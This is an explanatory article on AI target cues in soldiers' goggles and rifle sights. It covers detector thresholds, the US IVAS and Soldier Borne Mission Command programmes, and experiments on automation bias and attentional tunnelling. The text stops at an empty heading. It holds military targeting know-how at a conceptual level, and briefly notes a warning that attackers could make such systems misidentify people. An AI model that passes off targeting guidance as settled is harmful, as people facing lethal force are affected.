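# AI target cues for foot soldiers: what they change in what soldiers see, and whether soldiers trust them too much

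## How a machine's cue reaches a soldier's eye

A target cue is a mark, arrow, icon or sound that a machine uses to direct a person's attention to a possible target. The cue comes from aided target recognition (AiTR) software, which finds or classifies possible targets in sensor images and shows the result to a person, who decides what to do. Aircraft and armoured vehicles carried such aids first because they had the room and electrical power for the computers. Smaller chips and better image recognition have since let companies build the aids into rifle sights and head-mounted displays for foot soldiers. These displays are goggles or glasses that show images or symbols in front of the eyes, sometimes laid over the real scene.

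Target cues are both attractive and risky for infantry. A foot soldier looks for people who are hiding, often at night and often among people who are not enemies, and may have only a second or two to act. Whether a mark in the display helps the soldier act better in that time depends on how the system produced it.

### From sensor to symbol

A cue starts with a sensor. A low-light camera amplifies moonlight or starlight, while a thermal camera forms its image from heat, so a warm body stands out against cold ground. Primex, a headset that the Texas firm Twenty-Six Defense showed in October 2026, uses both, according to Terrill's *Twenty-Six Defense unveils new soldier-worn tech* (2026). Squads also use cameras on small drones. The U.S. Army's *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS* (2025) describes soldiers searching drone video by eye for long stretches,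 a job that Army researchers want to speed up with recognition software.

No later step can restore what the sensor fails to capture. With a fixed number of pixels, a wider view captures less detail. A camera with an image 1,920 pixels wide that covers 60 degrees has 32 pixels per degree. A man half a metre wide, standing 300 metres away, spans about a tenth of a degree, or three pixels. If the same camera had a lens that covered only 10 degrees, he would span eighteen.

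The detector comes next. It is now usually a neural network trained on labelled pictures, and it returns a list of regions in the image, each with a class label such as "person" or "truck" and a score, commonly between 0 and 1. A score of 0.8 can be read as "right eight times in ten" only if the developers have compared scores with how often the detector was right, in conditions like the ones the soldier faces.

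Conditions affect how well a detector works because it learns from examples. The Defense Post's *US Army Seeks Faster Target Recognition and Detection Capability* (2023) reports the Army's complaint that its existing software needed a large image database of each specific target, covering different terrain, poses, lighting and degrees of concealment, and that this limited detection in conditions outside the database. Image models have improved a good deal since then, so the complaint should not be used to judge current software. Current measurements are harder to find. DefenseScoop's *Anduril redesigns tech for Army's Soldier Borne Mission Command program* (August 2026) describes one of the newest military headsets in some detail, including the display's weight and field of view, but gives no figure for how often a detector in it is right.

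The software cues only the regions that score above a threshold, and the soldier has no way of knowing that it scored the others. The cue may be a box around the region, an arrow at the edge of the view if the object lies outside it, a symbol on a map, or a tone that seems to come from the object's direction. The software repeats this process many times a second, so a score that hovers near the threshold would make a box flicker. To prevent this, designers often require several frames in a row above the threshold before the software shows anything, which adds a short delay.

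Some cues don't come from the soldier's own sensor. In DefenseScoop's *Army awards more than $350M in contracts for Soldier Borne Mission Command*, Palmer Luckey, the founder of the defence company Anduril, said troops want to see the enemies "that somebody has located". A red symbol in the display can therefore stand for another soldier's report, and the man it marks may have moved since. Opponents could also use the network to attack the system. The Congressional Research Service's *Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)/Soldier Borne Mission Command (SBMC)* (2026) warns that an attacker who gained control of such a system could make it misidentify people and vehicles.

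### Moving the threshold

Someone has to set the threshold. In a made-up example, a squad faces the edge of a village, and the detector returns ten regions. Four are enemy soldiers: one in the open (score 0.95), one behind a low wall (0.80), one in deep shade (0.60) and one in a bush with little more than his face showing (0.35). The other six are a scarecrow (0.72), a farmer with a shovel (0.55), a tree stump (0.45), a goat (0.30), a fence post (0.20) and a rock (0.10).

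| Threshold | Enemies cued | Misses | False alarms | Share of cues that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 of 2 (100%) |
| 0.50 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| 0.25 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 of 8 (50%) |

A miss is a target that the machine fails to cue, and a false alarm is a cue on something that is not a target. Lowering the threshold for a cue reduces misses but adds false alarms. No threshold eliminates both, because a scarecrow can score higher than a soldier in the shade. That would take a detector that better separates the scores of soldiers from those of scarecrows. The right threshold depends on the job. A sentry post that expects infiltrators might accept cues on a goat and a stump, but a patrol in a busy market might not accept a cue on a farmer.

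The last column of the table gives the positive predictive value, which is the probability that a cued object really is a target. It is easy to confuse with reliability, the share of trials or cues on which the machine is right, and studies define reliability in different ways. Across all ten regions, including those it correctly left unmarked, the detector is right on 8 at the highest threshold, 7 at the middle one and 6 at the lowest. The highest threshold therefore has the best overall score, although it leaves half the enemy unmarked. At the middle threshold, the detector is 70% reliable if one counts regions and 60% reliable if one counts cues.

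An uncued target is any target in the scene that has no cue. In the village, this is a target the detector missed, but a man outside the camera's view is also uncued, however good the detector is.

### Goggles, glasses and sights

How a soldier sees the same box depends on the equipment that displays it. Conventional night-vision goggles amplify light in a tube and show about 40 degrees of the scene, compared with roughly 200 degrees for two healthy eyes. Digital goggles replace the tube with a camera and a screen, so the wearer sees only video. See-through glasses let the wearer see the real world directly and reflect symbols into his eyes. A rifle sight shows a narrow slice of the scene, often just a few degrees when it magnifies, and only in the direction the rifle points. A cue in the sight can therefore help a soldier judge something he has already aimed near, but it cannot draw his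 attention to something behind him.

These devices differ more in how lag affects them than in their shape. Suppose a soldier turns her head at 100 degrees a second and the software takes 50 milliseconds to place its box. Through see-through glasses she sees the real scene without delay, but the box trails its target by 5 degrees, which is almost 9 metres at a distance of 100 metres. It slides back into place when her head stops. On a video display the software can draw the box on the same frame it analysed. The box then stays on the target, but the whole picture is late, so what she sees does not match what her inner ear feels. Luckey told DefenseScoop that this mismatch makes people sick in headsets.

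Misaligned glasses cause a similar error even when nothing is moving. If the glasses sit one degree off the angle the software assumes, a box meant for a man at 300 metres appears about 5 metres to his side, possibly on someone else.

Armies have tried to combine the devices. In the U.S. Army's earlier IVAS headset, a short-range wireless link was to send the picture from a rifle's thermal sight to the display, so that a soldier could aim without putting an eye to the sight, according to *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)*, by the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E). Keeping rifle and display aligned remained a research problem. In its *Digital Soldier Targeting System Request for Information (RFI)* (2024), the Army asked industry for better ways to do this and for ways soldiers could covertly mark a target's location for one another.

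### Detecting, recognising, identifying

A box around a shape can mean that the system has detected, recognized or identified it. Detection means finding something that might matter. Recognition, or classification, means assigning it to a class, such as a person, a truck or a person with a rifle. Identification, in this context, means determining whether that person is a friend, an enemy or neither.

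Each step needs a more detailed image. In the 1950s the US Army scientist John Johnson worked out a rule of thumb from tests with human observers. In modern terms, an observer needs about two pixels across the narrow side of an object to detect it, eight to recognise its type, and thirteen to tell one model from another. By that rule, the three-pixel man in the wide camera can only be detected, while the eighteen pixels of the narrow lens are enough for any of Johnson's tasks. But even his most detailed task was to tell kinds of object apart, such as one model of tank from another, and no number of pixels will show whose side a man in a plain jacket is on. Judging that depends on what he is doing, where he is, who else is there and what the soldier knew beforehand.

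Careful official language distinguishes between detecting, classifying and identifying an object. In an April 2026 notice on clearing obstacles, the Army sought recognition tools to increase "the Soldier's ability to detect, classify, and identify threats" (DefenseScoop, 2026), wording that leaves the identifying to the soldier. The Congressional Research Service quotes Anduril's description of its Lattice software as able to "detect, track, and classify" objects around the operator, which does not mention identifying them.

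Displays do mark friends, but usually by a different method. Each soldier's radio transmits a position, and the software draws a symbol there. This is called blue force tracking, and Luckey presented it as a way of "not shooting at your own people". A comrade whose radio battery is dead has no symbol, and neither does a farmer, so a missing symbol is not evidence that someone is an enemy.

### Words for trust and attention

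Researchers who study how people work with machines use several terms for what can go wrong after the cue arrives. The differences matter because a remedy for one problem may have no effect on another.

Automation bias means accepting a machine's output instead of checking the evidence oneself. For example, a rifleman might see a box around a man by a wall and fire, when looking for another second would have shown him that the man was holding a shovel.

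Complacency is checking a machine too seldom because one assumes it is working. For example, a sentry's goggles might mark every fox and every returning patrol for three nights. On the fourth, she stops scanning the tree line herself, and a man the detector has missed walks out of the trees. Her mistake was to stop looking where the goggles showed no cue, rather than to follow a false one.

Both are forms of over-trust, which means relying on a machine more than its accuracy in that situation warrants. Disuse, the opposite, means ignoring a machine whose advice would have improved the result. For example, a squad whose glasses have drawn boxes around gateposts all morning learns to ignore the boxes, and that afternoon ignores one drawn around a machine gun.

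Calibration is the match between how much a person relies on a cue and how often that cue is right. A well-calibrated gunner adjusts his trust in his sight to the conditions. If its cues are nearly always right over open fields at noon but wrong about half the time in woods at dusk, he acts quickly on a cue in the field and examines every cue in the woods.

Attentional tunnelling occurs when one place or display holds a person's attention so strongly that they miss other important things. It can happen even when a soldier is right to trust a cue. For example, she may correctly watch a boxed window because there is a gunman behind it, and fail to see an unmarked second man in the ditch ten metres to the left. To notice him, she would have needed to focus less on the box or have more attention to spare.

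### The American programme

The largest effort to give infantry such displays has been American, and it has already failed once. In November 2018 the US Army gave Microsoft an agreement worth up to $22 billion over ten years to develop the Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS), a headset based on the company's HoloLens goggles. The Army bought 5,000 units of version 1.0 in 2022 and 5,000 of version 1.1 in 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service. Soldiers complained of headaches and nausea and found the headsets no better than the equipment they had. In April 2025 the Army approved the transfer of the contract to Anduril. It also cancelled the operational assessment of version 1.2 planned for that month, according to DOT&E. The Army will field none of these versions. The nearly 10,000 units are obsolete and will stay in storage, according to the *Weapon Systems Annual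 Assessment* (2026) by GAO, Congress's audit office. The effort cost about $1.8 billion, a figure auditors confirmed to the news site Task & Purpose (*The Army bought 10,000 IVAS headsets. Soldiers won't use them*).

Accounts differ on why the last version, 1.2, was dropped. An Army spokesperson told Task & Purpose that it had improved low-light performance and reliability enough but cost too much to produce at scale. GAO wrote that it did not adequately fix the problems users had reported, including poor low-light performance. The Army never ran the planned operational assessment of 1.2, so neither account could draw on its results.

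The successor is Soldier Borne Mission Command (SBMC). The public text of the U.S. Army's 2025 request for proposals, *Soldier Borne Mission Command (SBMC)*, describes it as a "fused digital awareness system" for units of company size and below. Three companies are building prototypes. Anduril won $159 million and the start-up Rivet $195 million in September 2025. Elbit America won $120.5 million in March 2026, according to Molinelli (2026), *Elbit America awarded contract to develop the Soldier Borne Mission Command system*. Elbit America has since renamed itself Twenty-Six Defense. Meanwhile, soldiers use about 400 of the old version 1.2 headsets as stand-ins to test software, and have worn them on patrol at the border with Mexico.

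Anduril's progress is the best documented. In early August 2026, soldiers of the 75th Ranger Regiment, a special operations infantry unit, tested its first version near Seattle. That version is a pair of glasses weighing about 110 grams, with a bar of night sensors that folds down over them. Two weeks later, Quay Barnett, who manages the company's soldier systems, told reporters that it was not the right solution for night use. The second version is a digital night-vision system with a view about 70% wider than current night vision, and it can show the same overlays by night as by day. Anduril will deliver 170 prototypes, and testing is due to begin in late January or early February 2027. The Army could choose between the competitors and make a production award in fiscal year 2028, which begins in October 2027. In August, the Army had not yet cleared the Rangers' comments for release, so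 the public information about their test comes from the manufacturer.

Rivet makes militarised smart glasses called Hard Spec. Its chief executive told Terrill (2026) that the company had delivered its first 70 prototypes by October 2026 (*Startup wants US soldiers to command AI agents through its smart glasses*). Anduril also has a side project with the manufacturer L3Harris to connect an existing night-vision goggle to the Lattice software, which the two firms planned to have ready for an Army exercise in summer 2026 (Munoz, *Special Report*). Congress is wary after IVAS, and Defense Daily's *HASC Wants Closer Look At Army's SBMC Program* reports that a House subcommittee has drafted provisions for a GAO report and a briefing on how the Army is buying SBMC.

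Whether any of these displays will cue targets by machine is less certain than the advertising suggests. Anduril promotes EagleEye, its own family of headsets, with the promise of "an AI partner embedded in your display" (Luckey, quoted in Overt Defense's *AUSA 2025*, 2025). Mobility Engineering Technology's *Anduril Brings AI-Powered Display to New EagleEye Army Helmets* lists advertised functions that include tracking threats behind walls and terrain through other units' sensors, cameras that cover the flanks and rear, directional sound, and alerts to radio emissions. The Army has confirmed much less. The public part of its request doesn't mention target recognition, but the detailed requirements are restricted and may well include it. The budget papers that Molinelli quotes mention "Artificial Intelligence (AI)-enabled data fusion", which could mean many things. An Army photographer's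 caption for the stand-in headset lists low-light and thermal sensors, 3D maps, a data radio and instant messaging (Montanaro, *Soldier Borne Mission Command Surrogate System C1M1 2025*, 2025).

Twenty-Six Defense advertises "rapid target acquisition" for the AN/PSQ-44 night-vision goggles it already produces. In IVAS 1.0, the Army used the phrase for the link between the rifle sight's camera and the display. The soldier still has to find the targets, although the phrase suggests that a machine does. This fits the conclusion of *Tracing the Future Soldier's Tech Stack*, a September 2026 survey of soldier technology in War on the Rocks, that existing capabilities "remain relatively modest".

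### Rifle sights and other armies

Rifle sights are further along than goggles. The Israeli company Smart Shooter makes the SMASH sight, whose software detects and follows objects in the sight's camera picture. The soldier picks a target, locks on and holds the trigger back, and the rifle fires only when the sight computes that the round will hit. Israeli troops use it, and by 2025 the British and US armies had bought it too, mainly for use against small drones. A drone in an empty sky is easy to detect because there are no civilians and few objects nearby that the software could mistake for it. Success against drones is therefore weak evidence of how well the same sight would work on men in a hedgerow.

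The US Army's new rifle sight, the XM157, helps soldiers aim at targets they have already found. It measures the range and draws a corrected aiming point, but it does not cue targets.

Most evidence on how cues affect soldiers comes from experiments rather than war, and researchers interpret it in four ways. Some hold that cues help soldiers find more targets, and find them sooner. Others think the harm outweighs this benefit, because a soldier drawn to the marked object notices less of everything unmarked. A third group worries mainly that soldiers follow wrong cues even when their own eyes could have corrected them. A fourth expects that soldiers who have seen enough false alarms will ignore cues that are right.

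## The case that cues help soldiers find more targets, sooner

People who expect cues to help point out that a soldier can closely examine only a small part of a scene at a time, and that he does it less well after some hours of watching. Software can check the whole camera picture many times a second, all night. In their view, the cue only tells the soldier where to look first, and he still judges what is there.

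Developers tend to make the case with little hedging. *Virtual reality framework for design and evaluation of multispectral computer vision algorithms* (2022), a paper on testing recognition software in simulation, says such software "will enable" soldiers with headsets to be more aware of their surroundings. Greg Jamieson, a University of Toronto engineer who has studied detection aids with Canada's defence research agency, makes a more careful claim. He told Motherboard, in *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot*, that the technology "doesn't have to be perfect" to be worth having.

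A made-up example shows why he could be right. Suppose a soldier working alone finds 60 of 100 hidden men, and a detector also marks 60. If the detector's misses are independent of his, only 16 men escape both, so together they find 84, which is 24 more than he finds alone. This assumes that he accepts the correct cues and searches the unmarked ground as carefully as he did before. The gain also depends on the detector marking men he would miss. If both miss the same 40 in deep shade, the detector adds nothing. A thermal camera and a human eye have different weaknesses, which is a reason to expect some gain.

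### Searching one object at a time

When a target looks much like the things around it, people usually have to inspect the candidates one by one, which psychologists call serial search. Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, give the standard formula for the average time this takes:

a + nT/2

Here n is the number of objects that are not the target, T is the time needed to look at and reject one of them, and a is the time needed to confirm the target and respond. The formula divides n by two because a searcher who stops when he finds the target checks, on average, half of the other objects first. A perfect cue sends him straight to the target, which cuts his search time to a + T, a saving of T × (n/2 − 1).

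The same laboratory, at Colorado State University, had already measured a saving of this kind. In *Visual Search in Augmented Reality*, Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2022) seated 25 people, mostly students, in a room with 32 toy-block objects spread across the half-circle in front of them. Each participant wore a HoloLens 2 headset, learned which object was the target, then looked for it either unaided or with one of three cues. The first was an arrow that pointed towards the target however the wearer turned. The second was a minimap, a plan of the room with the target highlighted. The third was an icon, a picture of the target that did not show where it was. The target was always present and the cues were always correct.

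The participants took 10.2 seconds on average without a cue, 9.2 with the icon, 6.7 with the minimap and 4.9 with the arrow. They also chose the wrong object less often with the arrow, on 7.3% of trials against 18.8% without a cue. The evidence on errors is weaker than the evidence on time, because the overall difference in errors between the four conditions fell just short of statistical significance.

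Warden and colleagues later used rounded times of 10 and 5 seconds to calculate that a was about 4.6 seconds and T about 0.33. They did not state n with this calculation, but 32, the number of objects in the room, fits. Unaided search then takes 4.6 + (32 × 0.33)/2, or 9.9 seconds, and cued search takes 4.6 + 0.33, or 4.9. One of the objects was the target, so n should strictly be 31, but that changes T by only about a hundredth of a second. Because the calculation uses two measurements to find two unknowns, it illustrates the formula but does not test it.

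The formula also helps explain why the other cues helped less. Someone with a minimap has to turn a plan view into a direction in the room, which in this experiment added about 1.8 seconds compared with the arrow. Someone with a picture can skip objects that are obviously the wrong colour or size but has to search the rest. If people took as long to confirm the target with the picture as with the arrow, the picture let them skip only about four of the 32 objects. The true number is probably somewhat higher, because Warden and colleagues expect people to compare more carefully when the picture stays in view. This suggests that telling a squad where a target is would help much more than describing what the target looks like.

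Nearly all of the 4.9 seconds with the arrow was *a*, the time to confirm and respond. A cue shortens that time only if the searcher skips the confirmation, which causes no errors in an experiment whose cues are never wrong. Warden and colleagues acknowledged that some participants may have followed the arrow blindly, and people who do that make mistakes when a cue is wrong.

### Night, distance and the view behind

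The saving depends on how many objects there are and how long a soldier takes to reject each one, so it should be largest where search is hardest. The first row below uses the numbers from the Colorado experiment. The other rows keep a at 4.6 seconds and change n or T to invented values.

| Scene | n | T (seconds) | Unaided | With a perfect cue | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Colorado room | 32 | 0.33 | 9.9 s | 4.9 s | 5.0 s |
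| Few objects | 8 | 0.33 | 5.9 s | 4.9 s | 1.0 s |
| Dim scene | 32 | 1.0 | 20.6 s | 5.6 s | 15.0 s |
| Dim, crowded scene | 100 | 1.0 | 54.6 s | 5.6 s | 49.0 s |

A trained soldier would do better unaided than the table suggests, because he starts with the doorways and hedges where he would hide. He then has fewer objects to inspect, so the cue helps him less.

Darkness increases T, since each dim shape takes longer to rule out. The best evidence on night search comes from Reiner, Hollands and Jamieson (2017), in *Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System*. They had 28 soldiers detect and identify simulated people in an immersive virtual environment, in day and night scenes, with and without a system that highlighted targets. In this line of research, according to Motherboard, screens surround the soldier, who looks through the sight of a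 modified rifle and sees yellow boxes around only some of the figures. The soldiers in the 2017 experiment detected targets better with the system, and it helped them most at night. Reiner and colleagues concluded that a detector is a useful aid for foot soldiers even when it is not perfectly reliable.

Distance makes search harder because figures look smaller and more of them fit into the same angle of view. *Spatial Accuracy Requirements for Visual Search Cues* (Graybeal, Gerrity and colleagues, 2024) reports results from 29 soldiers who steered a simulated thermal sensor on a monitor in a U.S. Army experiment. Each scene showed an arc of people on open ground, and the soldier had a minute to find the one holding a rifle. At the longest range, soldiers could detect him only by zooming in, which narrowed their view from 8 degrees to 2.7. At that range, they succeeded in 70.6% of trials without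 a cue and 99.3% with a perfect one. Across the experiment, most failures came from running out of time rather than picking the wrong person.

Perfect cues saved more time when the distant figures stood closer together. They cut the average time from 29.9 seconds to 16.4 when the figures were 20 metres apart, and from 49.1 seconds to 21.3 when they were half a metre apart. Inexact cues also helped. At the longest range, a cue 5 degrees to one side of the gunman still saved about 13 seconds on average. *Simulating Augmented Reality Spatial Accuracy Requirements for Target Acquisition Tasks* (Graybeal, Nguyen and Du Bosq, 2019) reported an earlier version with 18 soldiers, who also gained most from perfect cues at the longest range.

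Cues saved more time in crowded scenes, as the formula predicted, but the increase was smaller than predicted. The densest distant scene had about forty times as many people as the sparsest, yet the time saved only doubled, from 13.5 seconds to 27.8. Soldiers can probably rule out several figures in a crowd at a glance, and the one-minute limit cut off the longest searches. The formula is therefore a fair guide to where cues will help, but it doesn't reliably predict how many seconds they will save in a new setting.

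A cue should also help a great deal with targets outside the field of view. A soldier wearing night-vision goggles that show 40 degrees needs nine views to cover the full circle around him, and an arrow can replace most of that turning with one movement. The display in Graybeal's experiments used two cues for this, one on a ring that showed which way to turn the sensor and one above the target. The arrow can only help if a sensor is already pointed toward the target.

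Glumm, Kehring and White (2006), in *Effects of Tactile, Visual, and Auditory Cues About Threat Location*, tested directional cues with soldiers acting as vehicle gunners, who had to swing the crosshairs towards each threat while following messages. The soldiers hit 98% of the targets with cues and 64% without, and fired their first shot 26% sooner with cues. In the team's earlier experiment, where the targets were easier to see, participants acquired 100% with cues and 94% without. Cues added little when targets were easy to see, much as the formula implies.

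All the cues in Glumm's and Graybeal's experiments were scripted, and Graybeal's perfect cue was as accurate at the longest range as at the shortest. A real detector gets fewer pixels on a distant man, so it is likely to be weakest on some of the targets soldiers most need help finding. Darkness is less of a problem for a detector that uses a thermal camera. The case for a large gain from cues is therefore stronger at night than at long range.

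### Whether a mark hints at identity

Finding a person sooner is only useful if the soldier then identifies him correctly. Reiner and colleagues tested this by changing which people their system tended to mark. The system was more likely to detect hostile figures in one condition and friendly figures in another, and had no such bias in a third. The highlights did not label anyone as hostile or friendly, but in the two biased conditions a highlighted person was more likely than an unhighlighted one to be of the type the system favored.

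The researchers measured two quantities separately. Sensitivity is how well a soldier can tell enemies from friends. The decision criterion is how much evidence he needs before he calls someone an enemy. Sensitivity was higher for highlighted figures than for the rest. One plausible reason is that a soldier who finds someone sooner has longer to study him.

The soldiers' criterion for highlighted figures shifted with the detector's bias, so they did treat a mark partly as a sign of identity. But they shifted it less than they should have, a pattern known as "sluggish beta" after the symbol for the criterion. Suppose a scene holds 100 enemies and 100 friends, and the detector marks 90 of the enemies and 50 of the friends. Then 90 of the 140 marked figures are enemies (64%), compared with 10 of the 60 unmarked ones (17%). A soldier who made the best use of this difference would require somewhat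 less evidence before calling a marked figure hostile. A soldier with a sluggish beta also lowers the requirement, but by too little.

This is somewhat reassuring for supporters, because the soldiers used the hint without treating it as conclusive. It also means that a box meant only to show soldiers where to look can affect whom they take for an enemy. Justin Hollands, one of the researchers, told Motherboard that participants who knew about the bias were more likely to identify people in line with it, and that detection improved whichever way the system was biased. Reiner and colleagues suggest that telling soldiers about a known bias may help them identify people. To do that, developers must first have measured the bias in conditions close to those the squad will meet.

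### From finding targets to winning fights

Programme offices buy displays to help soldiers win fights and survive them, but the evidence that displays do this is thin. Levesque, Banko and Binsch (2015), in *Professional Soldier Assessment of a Rifle-mounted Target Hand-off System*, ran 64 missions in a military computer game with a Canadian infantry section of eight. In half the missions, a soldier could mark a point through his rifle sight, and the others then saw a red arrow or a flashing diamond in theirs. The marks appeared exactly where he had placed them.

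The marks made no statistically significant difference to how well the section fought. Against accurate enemy fire, it took 17 casualties in eight attacks with the marks and 15 in eight attacks without them. Levesque and colleagues also timed how long each enemy shooter survived after his first shot. Their best estimate was that the marks cut this time by about 20%, but the data were consistent with anything from a halving to a slight increase. The soldiers thought the system had made them more effective.

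The experiment tested only one section of eight soldiers, so only a large effect would have shown up. The soldiers also still had to do the hardest part of the job, finding the targets, before they could share them. A machine that finds targets might help them more. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that finding targets seconds sooner will reduce casualties.

### Clutter and workload

The usual objection to these cues is that the symbols get in the way. A panel that reviewed the U.S. Army's planned Land Warrior helmet display warned in the National Academies' *Tactical Display for Soldiers* (1997) that the display might degrade or block what a soldier normally sees with the naked eye. More symbols also give soldiers more to read and think about.

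Cues can reduce a soldier's workload as well as add to it, because searching is hard work. In Glumm's experiment, participants rated their workload 17% lower with cues and remembered 23% more from the messages they had to follow. Levesque and colleagues, however, found that mental demand was about 3% higher when soldiers used the marking system under heavy threat. This may be because Glumm's cues replaced a search, while Levesque's infantrymen received marks on top of everything else they were doing, and some also had to place them.

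Moving a cue away from the centre of the view can slow people down. Warden and colleagues placed each cue either in the middle of the display or about 15 degrees lower. People took 6.5 seconds on average with the cue in the middle and 7.3 seconds with it lower, and nearly all of that difference came from the icon. People did no better with the minimap, the most cluttered of the three cues, when it was in the middle, which suggests that its clutter offset the benefit of the central position.

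Three Australian studies from about 2018 tested the objection more directly. Price and Cahill, in *Exploring the impact of augmented night vision systems on cognitive workload*, simulated headsets that showed soldiers symbols such as routes, waypoints and the positions of friendly forces. Most of these symbols were not target cues, so the studies bear on how symbols in general affect a soldier's attention.

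In the largest study, 32 soldiers worked individually with two to seven icons in view while responding to repeated prompts, a standard measure of spare attention. As the amount of information grew, they responded more slowly and to fewer prompts. The decline was uneven and depended on what each added icon was for. Responses fell noticeably when the icon was irrelevant to the task and rose slightly when it helped. A second study, with eight soldiers, found that neither a full nor a pared-down display significantly affected mental burden, but Price and Cahill thought the simulated patrol was too easy to show an effect.

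So the objection applies to symbols a soldier doesn't need at that moment, and much less to one that does part of his job for him. A target cue is useful while he is looking for targets, but the same box may get in his way while he is helping a wounded man or talking to a farmer.

The first of the Australian studies is less reassuring. Eight soldiers carried out a night operation in the field with ordinary goggles, then repeated it in simulation with and without the augmented display. With the display, the two teams reached a waypoint 54% and 25% faster. But both teams using it failed to identify one target that soldiers had identified in the field and in the simulation without the display. The soldiers did not feel that the display had made them less aware of their surroundings.

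## The case that cues narrow what soldiers notice

The Australian trial in which both teams missed a target was small, and most of its symbols were not target cues. But the psychologist Christopher Wickens and his colleagues have argued since the 1990s that even a correct cue can make a person more likely to miss everything else while helping him find the marked object.

They accept that cues can help. Wickens helped run the Colorado experiment in which an arrow halved people's search time. He also co-wrote Kelley, McMahan and colleagues (2025), which had people search all around themselves for several targets and concluded that some kind of cue is important in such a task. The dispute is over what soldiers miss when they use cues.

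Wickens (2005), in *Attentional Tunneling and Task Management*, calls this narrowing attentional tunnelling and treats it as one way people fail to divide their time between tasks. His definition requires that attention stay in one place longer than is optimal, so a soldier who watches a boxed window is tunnelling only if she would have been safer glancing elsewhere now and then.

The earlier example, in which a soldier and a detector together found 84 of 100 hidden men, depends on the soldier searching the unmarked ground as carefully as he would have without the detector. He might search it less carefully for three reasons.

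### Capture, stopping and holding

When a bright box suddenly appears, it can draw a soldier's attention before the soldier decides where to look, much as a muzzle flash does. For a moment, the rest of the scene gets less attention. Warden (2024), in *Enhancing Visual Search Performance*, her doctoral dissertation at Colorado State, traces the idea to the psychologist Michael Posner. In 1980, Posner gave people a cue that indicated the target's location correctly 80% of the time. They did better when the cue was right and worse when the target appeared somewhere else. Warden also expects people to spread their attention over a smaller area when a mark is precise than when it is vague.

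Capture alone should be brief. It could make a soldier miss a man who dashes between two doorways just as the box appears, but it is a poor explanation for missing someone who stands in the open for ten seconds.

A cue can also make a soldier miss things by ending his search sooner, even if the mark isn't bright. People usually stop searching once they find what they are looking for. Without a cue, a soldier inspects many other objects on the way to the target and may come across a second threat by luck. By the search formula, he has an even chance of inspecting any particular other object before he reaches the target. With a perfect cue he inspects almost none, which is how the cue saves him time.

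Soldiers can avoid this loss if they keep searching after they find the marked target. But they may not have time, and they have little reason to continue once the display has shown them what they were looking for.

Holding occurs when a soldier keeps attending to the display, or to the object it marks, after he should have moved on. Researchers first worried about this in aircraft with head-up displays, which reflect flight symbols onto glass in front of the pilot so that he can read them without looking down. By 1980, researchers had noticed that pilots sometimes failed to take in both the symbols and the world behind them. Researchers at NASA later found in experiments that people have to shift their attention to move from one to the other, even though both lie in the same direction. A soldier reading a symbol can therefore look straight at a man behind it without noticing him.

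Wickens lists several conditions that produce tunnelling in pilots, including the position of a head-up display, compelling three-dimensional pictures, handling a fault, and complacency about automation. But a display that makes the main task easier can also free attention for other things. In a flight simulator, pilots who followed an immersive picture of a tunnel through the sky were more likely than other pilots to notice a change in the weather.

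### A nuclear device beside a tank

Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998) ran the experiment that did most to establish the view for soldiers, reported in *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*. They tested 16 people for the U.S. Army Research Laboratory. Eight were civilians at the University of Illinois, and eight were Army personnel, most of them attached to the university's officer training programme.

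Each participant played a scout in a small room whose walls showed hilly terrain. Glasses added green symbols to the view to imitate a helmet display. In every trial the terrain hid one routine target: a tank, a soldier or a land mine. An arrow, which was never wrong, pointed towards every tank and half of the mines, and turned into a lock-on symbol when the target came into view. Soldier targets were never cued. While searching, participants also had to press a button whenever a bar in the display grew past a marker.

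One trial in ten also contained a nuclear device, which never had a cue. The researchers told participants that reporting it took precedence over everything else. They made it stand out from the background more than the other targets did, and put it within 15 degrees of a tank or a soldier, where a searcher's gaze was likely to pass.

Participants found nearly all the tanks and soldiers. They found the device, the most important object in the scene, in 72% of trials when it lay near an uncued soldier, but in only 53% when it lay near a correctly cued tank.

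The mines show the benefit of cues most clearly, because they were cued only some of the time. Participants found mines much faster with cues but no more accurately, since they found nearly all of them either way. In this experiment, cues saved time on routine targets but made people more likely to miss the most important one.

Army participants were no better protected from this narrowing than civilians. The arrow and the displays affected both groups in the same way on nearly every measure, although with eight people in each group, the study could have detected only a large difference. The Army participants did remember better where targets had been in the terrain, apparently because they tied each one to a feature such as a hill.

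Yeh and colleagues cued every tank and no soldier, so some of the gap could come from differences between the tanks and soldiers themselves. They acknowledged that they never compared how easily people found the two without cues.

The other weakness is that participants could report only one object per trial. Once they had reported the tank and its direction, the scene went dark, so anyone who would have seen the device two seconds later never got the chance. The arrow made them more likely to find the tank first.

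The odds of reporting the device were about 2.6 to 1 (72 to 28) when it was beside a soldier and about 1.1 to 1 (53 to 47) when it was beside a tank. As a rough model, we can assume that a searcher has a fixed chance each second of spotting the device and another of spotting the routine target, and that he reports whichever he spots first. The odds of reporting the device then equal the chance of spotting it divided by the chance of spotting the routine target. A cue that made the routine target 2.3 times as easy to spot would therefore lower the odds from 2.6 to 1.1 without making anyone worse at spotting the device.

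A speed-up of that size is believable, because typical search times in the experiment ranged from about 5 to 15 seconds and cues shortened them a great deal. A race would also explain the odd finding that, when people did report the device, they reported it sooner beside a cued tank than beside an uncued soldier. If people find the target quickly, they report the device only when they find it even sooner. Yeh and colleagues offered another explanation, that the arrow led people to turn their heads towards the right area sooner.

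So stopping the search could account for the whole loss, and the experiment does not show that the arrow kept anyone from seeing what was in front of them. The loss still matters, because participants knew that the device took priority over the tank and could have looked around before reporting the tank, but often seem not to have done so. A soldier who fires at the first marked man may also lose his chance to deal with the second.

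The experiment gives less evidence on whether the symbols hold attention once they have drawn it. The researchers either fixed the symbols to one place on the display or tied them to the terrain, so that they moved as the head turned. If symbols on the display hold attention, tying them to the terrain should free some of it. People found the device more often with the tied symbols, but the difference was statistically reliable only when the device was beside uncued soldiers. Cues also had no effect on how well people monitored the bar in the display, although that task may have been too easy to reveal one.

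### When people trust the cue less

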